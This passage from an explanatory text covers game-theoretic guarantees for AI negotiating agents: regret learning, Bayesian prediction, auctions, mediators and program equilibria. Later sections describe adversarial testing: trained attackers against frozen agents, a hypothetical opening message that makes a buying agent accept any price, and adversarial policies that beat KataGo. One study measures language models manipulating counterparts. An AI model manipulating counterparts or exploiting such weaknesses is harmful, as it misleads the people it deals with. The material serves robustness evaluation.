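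They give three methods for keeping regret low. The first assumes a tool that can solve a hard optimization problem in every round. The second avoids this by measuring the gain from changing the policy in one round at a time, but with two players it requires γ ≤ 1/8. If the supplier has two actions, this means all the agent's past actions together can change the supplier's probability of cooperating by at most 6.7 percentage points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that much extra cooperation adds at most 0.053 to the agent's payoff in the next round, and less after that, while cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by at least 0.2. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover suppliers that would make cooperation worthwhile in this game.

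The third method allows stronger reactions, so it can cover a tit-for-tat supplier that makes a random move now and then. Every player can remember only a fixed number of rounds and must give each action some minimum probability. The supplier may occasionally switch to a new strategy, but it can't keep changing at a steady rate. If the total amount of change stays the same, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds.

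The second and third methods also use the supplier's complete strategy for each round once that round is over, including what the supplier would have done after histories that never occurred. A company, however, sees only the deliveries that happened.

Liu and colleagues tested the second method in Stag Hunt, where two players earn 1 each if both hunt a stag and 0.5 each if both hunt a hare. If only one hunts a stag, that player earns 0.1 and the other earns 0.8. Over 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, the method led the players to the better equilibrium more often. Both players used the same method, so the experiment doesn't test how the method would do against a supplier that learns differently.

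### Learning the conventions of a market

The two-supplier proof depends on the agent knowing nothing before its first message. If the company has records of how other buyers and suppliers deal with each other, the agent can learn which opening they expect.

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) makes this idea precise for a *socially intelligent* population. Each member has low external regret against any partner, and any two members do about as well together as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. For example, members might use their first few moves to reveal their preferences, then play an agreed equilibrium.

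Neither condition is enough alone. Two learners with low external regret can settle into an outcome that is bad for both, and watching them won't teach the agent anything better. If members cooperate well with each other but may treat outsiders however they like, one wrong move in the handshake can cause permanent punishment, so the agent would have to imitate a member perfectly.

When both conditions hold, the agent can use an *imitate-then-commit* strategy. It imitates a member for the first few rounds to learn the partner's preferences. It then commits to a mixed strategy to which the partner's best response leaves it about as well off as it has been so far. A partner with low external regret will respond to this strategy nearly as well as it can.

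The agent needs to imitate only the opening, but even this can take a lot of data. Suppose each side has three actions and there are two possible sets of preferences. To bring the imitation error down to 0.05, the proof requires about 1.7 million recorded interactions for a two-round opening and about 41 million for a three-round opening. This bound may be pessimistic, but very few companies have records on this scale.

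The guarantee also concerns the partner's payoff. Loftin and colleagues measure *altruistic regret*, which is how far the partner's payoff falls below what it would get in its least favorable equilibrium among those in the definition. They also expect the agent to do well when its partner does. In the buffer game, an agent that always uses a ten-day buffer gives the supplier 3 and has no altruistic regret, but it earns only 1 itself.

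Suppliers may also treat a software agent differently from how they treated the buyers in the records. In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) imagine an assistant that allocates work within a team and often ignores what colleagues say about their personal constraints, so the colleagues stop mentioning them. Records of conversations between people might contain no examples of this silence, and the assistant may not have learned to ask about constraints.

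### Predicting a counterpart that is predicting back

An agent could instead build a model of its supplier and choose the best response to it. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each strategy it thinks the supplier might use, and updates these probabilities after every delivery. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to the true strategy, which predicts every delivery correctly, and 99% to strategies that give each delivery's actual outcome a 50% chance. After ten deliveries, the agent gives the true strategy a 91% chance.

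Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that such learning can work when both players do it. Each player's prior must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives the other's actual strategy positive probability. If both also respond optimally to their beliefs, they eventually predict each other's play accurately and come close to playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

These predictions only have to be accurate about what actually happens. An agent that thinks 80% of suppliers are like F opens with a firm message. If the supplier is G, the agent soon predicts correctly that it will get no discount, but it has already lost the discount by then. The prior still helps on average, because if the estimate is right, the agent gets the discount from 80% of suppliers. This supports only a promise about a randomly chosen supplier.

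It's also hard to ensure a grain of truth. As Loftin and Oliehoek explain, the agent's prior must include the supplier's strategy, but that strategy depends on the supplier's beliefs about the agent, which depend on the agent's prior. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this circularity is hard to resolve in many games. If both players consider the same reasonably broad class of strategies, the best responses to their beliefs can lie outside that class. For example, an agent might consider every supplier strategy that reacts only to the last five rounds. The agent's own Bayesian calculations use the whole history, so a supplier that assumed the agent also reacted only to the last five rounds would assign zero probability to the agent's actual policy.

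Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that in some games where players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. In matching pennies, an agent that expects heads 70% of the time has a clear best response. If the supplier predicts that response, it changes its own move, which makes the agent's prediction wrong. Foster and Young prove that the predicted probabilities can stay far from the true ones in a positive fraction of rounds. The calibrated forecasts in the previous section avoid this problem because they only have to be right on average over many rounds.

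*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) answers the objection about priors by constructing a class of strategies that includes the Bayesian agents themselves. Constructing such a class is difficult because two programs can't always predict each other by simulation. If each simulates the other, neither finishes, and a program that predicts its own output can do the opposite.

The solution uses *reflective oracles*, which *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced for game theory. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can consult the same oracle. It can answer at random in borderline cases, so a program designed to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts produces each output half the time. With such an oracle, a Bayesian agent's prior can contain other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

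This proves that a grain of truth is logically possible, but no ordinary program can implement the oracle exactly, and both players must use priors over this special class. Even with the right prior, the agent can still choose the wrong first message.

### Language models that know what the other side wants

A negotiating agent may have a good model of its counterpart and still fail to use it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten contract terms, such as price, warranty and delivery date. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations. A score of 0 means the outcome was no better than walking away, and 1 means an ideal contract.

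| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's mean score | Seller's mean score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. There is no sign that the information helped the seller.

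The models did understand the information. Cosentino and colleagues analyzed the reasoning the models wrote before each offer. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' statements about the seller's main priorities were correct. But when agents conceded on terms they believed the other side valued, they usually got little or nothing on their own priorities in return. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior finish received almost the same price as sellers that didn't.

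The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. A supplier that discovers this can open with a higher price. Cosentino and colleagues also had both agents name a concession and a demand before every offer. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% without making the agreed contracts more efficient.

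Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap inside the models. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated games with two actions per player against opponents that drew their moves from a fixed distribution. They trained linear probes to estimate this distribution from each model's internal activity just before it chose an action. A best response to the estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

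Llama closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play. The estimate decoded from its activity was good enough to close 96% of the remaining gap. The models' beliefs also became less consistent with Bayesian updating over time. By round 10, the correlation between their updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value.

These opponents were easier than a supplier that learns, because their behavior never changed. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. Adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt changed what the models did but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. A company could instead have ordinary code calculate the best response from the model's estimate. But a supplier could still distort the estimate on purpose, so the agent would also need a loss limit like those described earlier.

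## Getting a stronger guarantee from the rules of the interaction

An agent that predicts its counterpart's behavior can predict wrongly, or predict correctly and still act badly. Under some rules, one action is best whatever the counterpart does, so the agent does not need to predict. A company rarely writes the rules alone, but it can often choose which auction to enter or which contract to sign.

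### Why honest bids are safe in a second-price auction

Suppose a haulier auctions a place on tomorrow's truck, and the place is worth 10 euros to the company. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The table shows the company's profit.

| Highest rival bid | Company bids 8 | Company bids 10 | Company bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
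| 11 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Bidding less than 10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between the company's bid and 10, and the company then misses a profit. Bidding more than 10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and the company's bid, and the company then overpays. Bidding 10 is therefore a *dominant strategy*, one that does at least as well as every alternative whatever the others do. The agent doesn't need to forecast its rivals' bids, even if those rivals are careless, hostile or trained on many past auctions.

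The company has to trust the auctioneer instead. A seller who reads the bid of 10 can enter a fake bid of 9.90 and take almost all the profit, so someone other than the seller should open the bids.

Sellers need protection too, because bidders can pay each other outside the auction. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), the bidder who values the item most pays the others a tiny amount, they learn to bid zero, and the seller earns nothing.

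### How repetition undoes the argument

Now suppose the haulier holds the auction every day and sets each day's minimum price at 90% of the company's previous bid. There is no minimum on the first day, and the strongest rival always bids 4. An agent that bids 10 every day earns 6 on the first day, but the minimum is 9 from then on, so it earns only 1 a day. An agent that bids 5 every day also earns 6 on the first day, but its minimum is then only 4.50, so it earns 5.50 a day. Over ten days, bidding honestly earns 15 euros and bidding 5 earns 55.50.

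Once a day's minimum is fixed, 10 is still the best bid for that day. Honest bidding fails over the ten days because each bid also raises the next day's price. The seller can fix this by committing to a minimum that doesn't depend on the company's own bids, but the company then needs a way to check that the seller keeps that commitment.

Rivals that learn cause a similar problem even if the seller never changes the rules. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studied repeated second-price auctions between two agents that used exponential weights. One user valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. With honest bids the price would have been 0.5, but the average price was about 0.27.

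The high-value agent soon learned to bid above 0.5. All such bids win at the same price, so it had no reason to prefer 1 over 0.6. The other agent then lost every auction, so all its bids earned zero and it had no reason to keep bidding 0.5. Its bids spread out between 0 and 0.5.

A user who values the item at 0.4 can exploit this. If the user reports 0.4 honestly, the agent always loses to the rival, whose value is 0.5. If the user reports 1 instead, the agent wins almost every auction at an average price of 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 each time. The dominance argument holds the rival's bids fixed, so it leaves out how high bids now lower the rival's bids later.

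The result is reversed in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Someone who bids their true value earns nothing, but Kolumbus and Nisan find that users should report their true values to their learning agents. If two mean-based agents settle into a stable pattern, the one with the higher value wins and pays about the other's value, as it would if both bid honestly in a second-price auction.

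### Users who mislead their own agents

The incentive to misreport also exists outside auctions. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) analyzes the "meta-game" in which users choose what to tell their agents before the agents play.

Suppose two suppliers sell the same part. The market price is 120 euros minus one euro for every unit the two produce in total, and each unit costs 60 euros to make. Each supplier tells its learning agent a production cost, and the agents then learn how much to produce. The figures scale up an example from the paper.

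| Costs reported to the agents | Units produced | Market price | Actual profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 (honest) | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
| 45 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| 48 and 48 | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

A supplier that reports 45 makes its own agent produce too much. The rival's agent responds by producing less, which more than makes up for the loss from overproducing. But the rival can do the same, and in the equilibrium of the meta-game both report 48 and earn less than if both had reported honestly.

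Even a user with a dominant strategy can gain by misreporting payoffs to their own agent. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, the user earns 2 from the dominant action. If the user overstates one payoff, their agent chooses the other action half the time. The counterpart's agent then learns a different response, and the user's average payoff rises to 3. The false report works like a commitment in a Stackelberg game.

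So a company that knows its supplier's agent has low regret still can't predict how the agent will behave, because the supplier may have given it false payoffs.

### Deposits and promised payments

A contract can change what the counterpart gains from each action. In the buffer game, suppose the supplier puts a deposit worth 3 points in escrow with a third party and loses it if delivery takes more than two days. A two-day delivery still earns the supplier 1 whatever buffer the agent chooses, and any later delivery now earns it at most 0, so delivering in two days is dominant. The agent can then use a two-day buffer and earn 3 without convincing the supplier that it will do so.

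The escrow holder must have the money before the first delivery and must be able to verify arrival dates. If the company alone decided which deliveries were late, it could collect deposits dishonestly.

The supplier also has to sign. If it expects the ten-day equilibrium without a deposit, it expects to earn 3, and the deposit would reduce this to 1. The company would gain exactly the 2 points that the supplier loses, so it couldn't compensate the supplier and still benefit.

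A mediator can sometimes influence behavior by promising a payment it never has to make. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, describe two parties that must each choose a message format for their negotiating agents. If both use free language, they earn 5 and 3. If both use structured messages, they earn 3 and 5, and a mismatch gives each of them −2. A mediator promises the first party a bonus of 6 if it chooses free language and the other doesn't. Depending on the second party's choice, the first party then earns 5 or 4 from free language and −2 or 3 from structured messages, so free language is dominant. The second party can anticipate this and chooses free language too, so the mediator never owes the bonus. This requires both parties to believe that the mediator could pay, and the mediator must be able to observe the formats.

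### Mediators that act for those who delegate

A mediator can also choose actions on behalf of the parties. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0. Suppose a mediator publishes a plan to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for the delegating player if only one does. The table shows the agent's payoff.

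| | Counterpart delegates | Counterpart cooperates by itself | Counterpart defects by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Agent cooperates by itself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects by itself** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is dominant and guarantees the agent at least 1, the security value. The mediator must follow its published plan, and nobody who has delegated may act separately afterwards. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent facing a defector earns 1 whether or not it delegates.

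Tewolde and colleagues tested several such arrangements in four games with six agents built on language models from 2024 and 2025. The agents themselves proposed mediators or payment contracts and voted on which proposal to use. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the average result was 0.07 without any arrangement, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts.

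Individual models differed widely from the averages. With mediators, GPT-4o scored only 0.24, while one version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.87. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as dominant but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In a simulation where better-performing models gradually replaced the others, cooperation rose to nearly 100% under both mediators and contracts. A company that deals with whichever supplier agents exist today can't count on the weaker ones having been replaced.

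### Programs that read each other's code

Two agents can do without a mediator if each can read the other's program before acting. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs instead of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both can submit the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both then cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

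This equilibrium is fragile, since even an extra space in the code makes two programs different. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate without being identical. Such a program looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

Another approach is for a program to cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its choice. The small probability ensures that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which every player earns at least its security value. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that simulation alone can't achieve all of these outcomes unless the programs share random numbers.

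Each party has to know that the program it reads is the one that will run. For a language-model agent, the program includes the model's weights, its prompt and its tools. The prompt may contain the highest price the company would pay, so the company might want a trusted host to compare the programs in private.

### Changing instructions so that nobody does worse

An agreement is harder to reach when the parties disagree about what would happen without it, as in the deposit example. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes that make this disagreement irrelevant. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal (the party an agent represents) at least as well off as under the original instructions, no matter how the agents would have played.

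In their example, two countries claim the same desert, and each lets a representative decide whether to demand or yield it and whether to send an army. If only one country sends an army, that country earns 5 and the other loses 5, so by default both send armies. The countries can instead instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home but, if both demand the desert, to treat the outcome as if it were a war.

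| Representatives' choices | Result with armies | Result under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Since the representatives still count a clash as −3 each, they face the same decision as before and should make the same demands. Neither country has to estimate how likely a clash is. The argument assumes that representatives never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

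The instructions must be binding and visible to both sides, and each must apply only if the other country gives the matching instruction. Otherwise a country could secretly send its army and earn 5. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. Nobody has to read the agent's instructions to check these promises, but others discover a broken promise only afterwards, so the company would still want a penalty large enough to deter the agent from breaking one.

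*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the improvement into the programs themselves. They first compute what they would have done by default. If the result is wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace it with an outcome that is better for both.

Payments make such improvements possible in more games. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which each player loses 9 if both dare. If only one dares, it earns 5 and the other earns 1, and if both yield, each earns 3. The payoffs therefore total 6 unless both dare.

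1. The players agree to choose "dare" or "yield" only as symbols. Whatever the symbols, they will then take real actions with a total payoff of 6.
2. If both symbols are "dare", they pay 24 to whoever holds a certain security and split the rest so that each ends up with −9. For any other symbols, they make payments between themselves to reproduce the original payoffs.
3. Before they choose, they sell the security to an outsider and divide the price equally.

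The players have the same incentives as before, plus a fixed gain. An outsider who thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance that both choose "dare" would pay up to 0.67, or 0.33 for each player. The price stays hidden in escrow until the game is over, because seeing it could change what the players expect of each other. Someone must also enforce the payment of 24, because the players would prefer not to pay once both have chosen "dare".

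Many games have several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to use, which gives them a second bargaining problem. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on random games, payments made safe improvements more common but generally made this second problem harder.

### Matching rules against free negotiation

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether formal rules produce better results than conversation. Five agents, such as job seekers, each wanted one of five partners, such as companies, and everyone knew everyone's preferences. The experiment compared five matching mechanisms with two kinds of free negotiation, which lasted up to 30 rounds. It used five sets of preferences, three cover stories (jobs, high schools and nursery schools) and two models, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each combination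 was run 100 times, for a total of 21,000 matchings.

In *deferred acceptance*, each proposer submits a ranking of possible partners, and a program applies to the first choice on the proposer's behalf. Each partner provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others. The program then applies to the rejected proposers' next choices, and the process repeats until there are no more rejections. If the rankings are honest, the result is stable, meaning that no proposer and partner would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Honest ranking is dominant for the proposers but not for the partners. No mechanism can guarantee stability and make honesty dominant for everyone.

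Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs, the figure was never above 60%. When proposers chose whom to talk to, it was usually below 70% but reached 99% or 100% in three settings.

The simplest mechanism, *random serial dictatorship*, lets proposers choose in random order from the partners still available. At least 99% of its matchings were efficient, meaning no proposer could have done better without another doing worse. With negotiation in random pairs, at most 46% of matchings were efficient.

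The agents also ranked their options honestly more often than people did in earlier experiments. Agents and people had the same two sets of preferences in the first two rows, but the instructions differed in the third row.

| Mechanism | Is honesty dominant for proposers? | Honest agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
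| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

But making honesty the dominant strategy didn't always produce honest rankings. In *top trading cycles*, proposers trade their priorities with partners in closed loops. Honesty is dominant there too, but Gemini's honesty rate was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, where proposers can gain by lying.

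Each proposer made only one decision per trial, so the experiment doesn't show whether proposers would stay honest if their counterparts could learn from earlier rankings. Some agents mentioned mechanism names and dominant strategies that were not in their prompts. They may have recognized the mechanisms from textbooks, so a newly designed mechanism could do worse.

### When counterparts misunderstand the rules

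Many of the guarantees above don't depend on the counterpart's understanding, so they hold even when real counterparts make such mistakes. In a single second-price auction, a bid of 10 is best even if every rival bids at random. The company's own agent can still bid something else, as one of the models in Albayaydh and Zhao's auctions usually did, but the company can use ordinary code to submit the bid instead.

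Delegating to the mediator likewise earns at least 1 point against a confused counterpart, and the company loses only the extra point from cooperation. If the contract sends the forfeited deposit to the company, the agent with a two-day buffer gets 3 points either from an on-time delivery or from the deposit.

Guarantees about everyone's results are weaker. A matching is reliably stable only if the proposers report their rankings honestly, and a seller's revenue depends on how all the bidders behave. Simple rules seem to help, since agents were almost always honest under random serial dictatorship. Under the more complicated efficiency-adjusted mechanism, lying often left agents with worse partners than honesty would have.

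Safe Pareto improvements are the most sensitive to how a game is described, because they assume that agents play games with the same structure in the same way. Hoshino and colleagues found evidence against this assumption. The same matching problems ended efficiently in 60% of trials when the prompt described a job market and in 67% when it described schools. A representative told to treat a clash without armies as a war might therefore make bolder demands than it would if armies were involved. The result could be worse for one country than the default, even if both representatives followed their instructions. Using the same words and payoffs in both games, and changing only what the choices trigger afterwards, would remove this particular difference.

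## Testing against counterparts that are allowed to learn

Most negotiating agents are built on language models, and nobody can prove how such a model will answer a supplier's next message. The company can test the agent before deployment, but the results depend heavily on the counterparts used in the tests.

### What a clean record against a panel is worth

Suppose the vendor runs 300 independent practice negotiations with suppliers drawn at random from a panel, and the buying agent never breaks a rule. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this clean record would be (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% for p = 1%. The vendor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With n clean trials, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If the agent breaks a rule in one negotiation, the vendor needs 473 trials in total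 to support the 1% limit.

The vendor has to choose the number of trials in advance, because a tester who stops as soon as the record looks good will sometimes get a good record by luck. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), which compares programs for a digital card game, fixed the number of games beforehand for a similar reason. The programs were so evenly matched that even 1,000 games left an uncertainty of 3 percentage points either way.

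The trials also have to be independent. If the vendor runs ten negotiations with each of 30 suppliers, and a given supplier either always triggers the failure or never does, the test has only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5%.

Even a correct limit applies only to suppliers drawn from that panel. Suppose one opening message in 500 makes the agent accept any price, and the panel's suppliers choose their openings at random. The agent then has a 55% chance of passing all 300 trials. A supplier that discovers this message will use it every time and always succeed, although the vendor's statement about the panel is still true.

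Results from one kind of task may not carry over to another, even when counterparts do not learn. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) measured how often six language models manipulated others in tasks such as bargaining, sales and debate. They ranked the models on each of five tasks, using the runs in which the prompt permitted manipulation. The average correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.055, and the most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales. Each correlation is imprecise because it compares only six models, but there is little sign of a general tendency to manipulate that one test could measure.

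The main cause also differed between tasks. It was the penalty for lying in bargaining and product quality in sales. A panel test therefore has to vary the pressures that matter for the task being tested.

Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, report better results within game-theoretic scenarios. After 5 to 10 calibration scenarios, their method explained only about half the variation in a model's behavior in new scenarios, but this could still help a company choose which tests to run.

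### Calculating a best response

An agent's *exploitability* is how much a counterpart's best response earns above the value of the game. The inspection game described earlier has a security value of 2, but an agent that counts half the deliveries can average as little as 1.5. If the game is zero-sum, the agent's exploitability is 0.5.

Once the company freezes the agent's policy, the counterpart faces a single-player decision problem. In a small game, a program can solve it exactly by working backward from the last move.

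Suppose the agent offers a supplier 200 euros for a part that costs the supplier 150 euros to make. After each refusal, there is a 5% chance that the agent ends the negotiation. Otherwise, it raises its offer by 20 euros, up to a final offer of 300.

| Agent's offer | Supplier's profit if it accepts | Expected profit if it refuses and then plays as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (final) | 150 | 0 |
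| 280 | 130 | 143 |
| 260 | 110 | 135 |
| 240 | 90 | 129 |
| 220 | 70 | 122 |
| 200 | 50 | 116 |

Each entry in the last column is 95% of the better option in the row above. The supplier's best response is to refuse five times and accept the final offer. If the part is worth 350 euros to the company, the agent earns 150 euros from a supplier that accepts the first offer, but only 39 on average from one that plays the best response. Testing only against suppliers that accept the first profitable offer would not reveal this difference.

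The calculation proves that no supplier with this cost can expect more than 116 euros from a single negotiation with this agent. The company can also use it to repair the agent. If the agent walks away after 30% of refusals, the supplier's best response is to accept the first offer. But a supplier whose cost is 190 euros would still refuse, so the company has to repeat the calculation for every cost it considers possible.

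Such calculations are feasible in some small games but not in the board game Go, which has about 10^172 possible states, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. A negotiation in ordinary language has far more possible histories than Go has states.

### Training a counterpart against the frozen agent

When the exact best response is out of reach, the company can train a counterpart to look for one:

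1. Freeze everything that affects the agent's choices, including the model version, the prompt and the tools. If the agent keeps a memory, freeze the rule that updates it and let the memory itself change, as it would in use.
2. Decide what the attacker can access. Wang and colleagues gave theirs *gray-box access*, meaning that it could run the agent on any input but couldn't read its internal weights. A supplier has similar access if it can buy a copy of the agent and practice on it.
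3. Choose the attacker's reward, such as the supplier's profit or the number of rules the agent breaks.
4. Train the attacker and save a copy at fixed budgets, for example after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 practice negotiations.
5. Run each saved copy against the agent in fresh negotiations, and report the agent's average loss for each budget. Reusing the negotiations that picked out the best copy would exaggerate the loss.
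6. Repeat the training from several starting points and report the worst result as well as the average.

The result is a curve of loss against training budget, where each point shows a loss that a trained counterpart caused. If a supplier trained on 1,000 negotiations raises the average price by 8%, the agent's true worst case is at least that bad. But a supplier that fails to raise the price after 10,000 negotiations may have started from a poor strategy or stopped training too early, so its failure doesn't establish an upper limit on how much another supplier could raise the price.

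A trained attacker can still reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary play. In the card-game experiment, programs that were closely matched when they played each other were 28 points apart when they faced a learner trained to beat them. Each program faced only one training run, so some of this gap may be due to luck in training.

The choice of the attacker's reward matters most when the two sides' interests partly overlap. An attacker rewarded only for hurting the buying agent will refuse every offer, which would leave the company with nothing whichever buying agent it used. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows this problem in a game where players collect coins. The purely hostile attacker learned to collect none, so every agent scored zero and the test could not distinguish good agents from bad ones.

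When the method kept attackers rational, they found more useful weaknesses. In a cooking game, one found that its partner always acted as if they would move around each other clockwise. The equivalent for the buying agent is an attacker that maximizes the supplier's profit. The company may still want a hostile attacker to test hard limits such as the spending cap, because those limits should hold whatever the supplier wants.

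### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained attackers that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, even though Go seems like an easy case for robust AI. The best Go programs are far better than any human, and they practice against an opponent in every training game.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacker instead played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with older, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as its win rate rose. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

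The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack with a fixed rule and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training this *cyclic attack* took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

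Human amateurs beat both attackers at Go, although KataGo beats professionals. A panel of strong players would therefore have told KataGo's developers almost nothing about this weakness. Human experts could also learn the cyclic attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, started a small share of training games from positions typical of the attack. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the vulnerability.

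They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows the results for these programs and for the undefended network. More search makes a Go program stronger, and KataGo's December 2023 network was already superhuman when it searched 64 positions per move.

| Go program | Attacker | Positions searched per move by the program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | First cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
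| KataGo, 2022 | First cyclic attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | New type of attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
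| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defenses worked well against old attacks. The December 2023 network never lost to the original cyclic attacker, and the vision transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to it when searching 512 positions. So if a vendor reports that its agent resists every published attack, a buyer learns little about how it would handle new ones. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid network that greatly reduces the success of an existing cyclic attacker, but Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that the network's robustness can only be judged against a new attacker.

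The defenses made attacks require more computing power. The separately trained attacker in the table won more than 60% of games after 500 days of training on one graphics processor, when the nine-round program searched 256 positions. When the program searched 4,096 positions, the attacker was still winning only 4% after 1,401 days and had stopped improving. But the attacker from the last of the nine rounds, which had used about five times as much computing power, won 42% of games even when the program searched 65,536 positions. A tester who had tried only the first attacker might have wrongly concluded that the program was safe if it searched enough positions.

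Some earlier rounds were misleading in the same way. Three of the defended versions seemed much harder to beat than the others, but the final attacker beat those too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

In the nine-round defense, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Because defending against a known attack takes comparatively little computing power, Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work if someone finds a faster way to produce them. They also suggest defenses that keep learning during use, so the attacker could no longer practice against a fixed defender.

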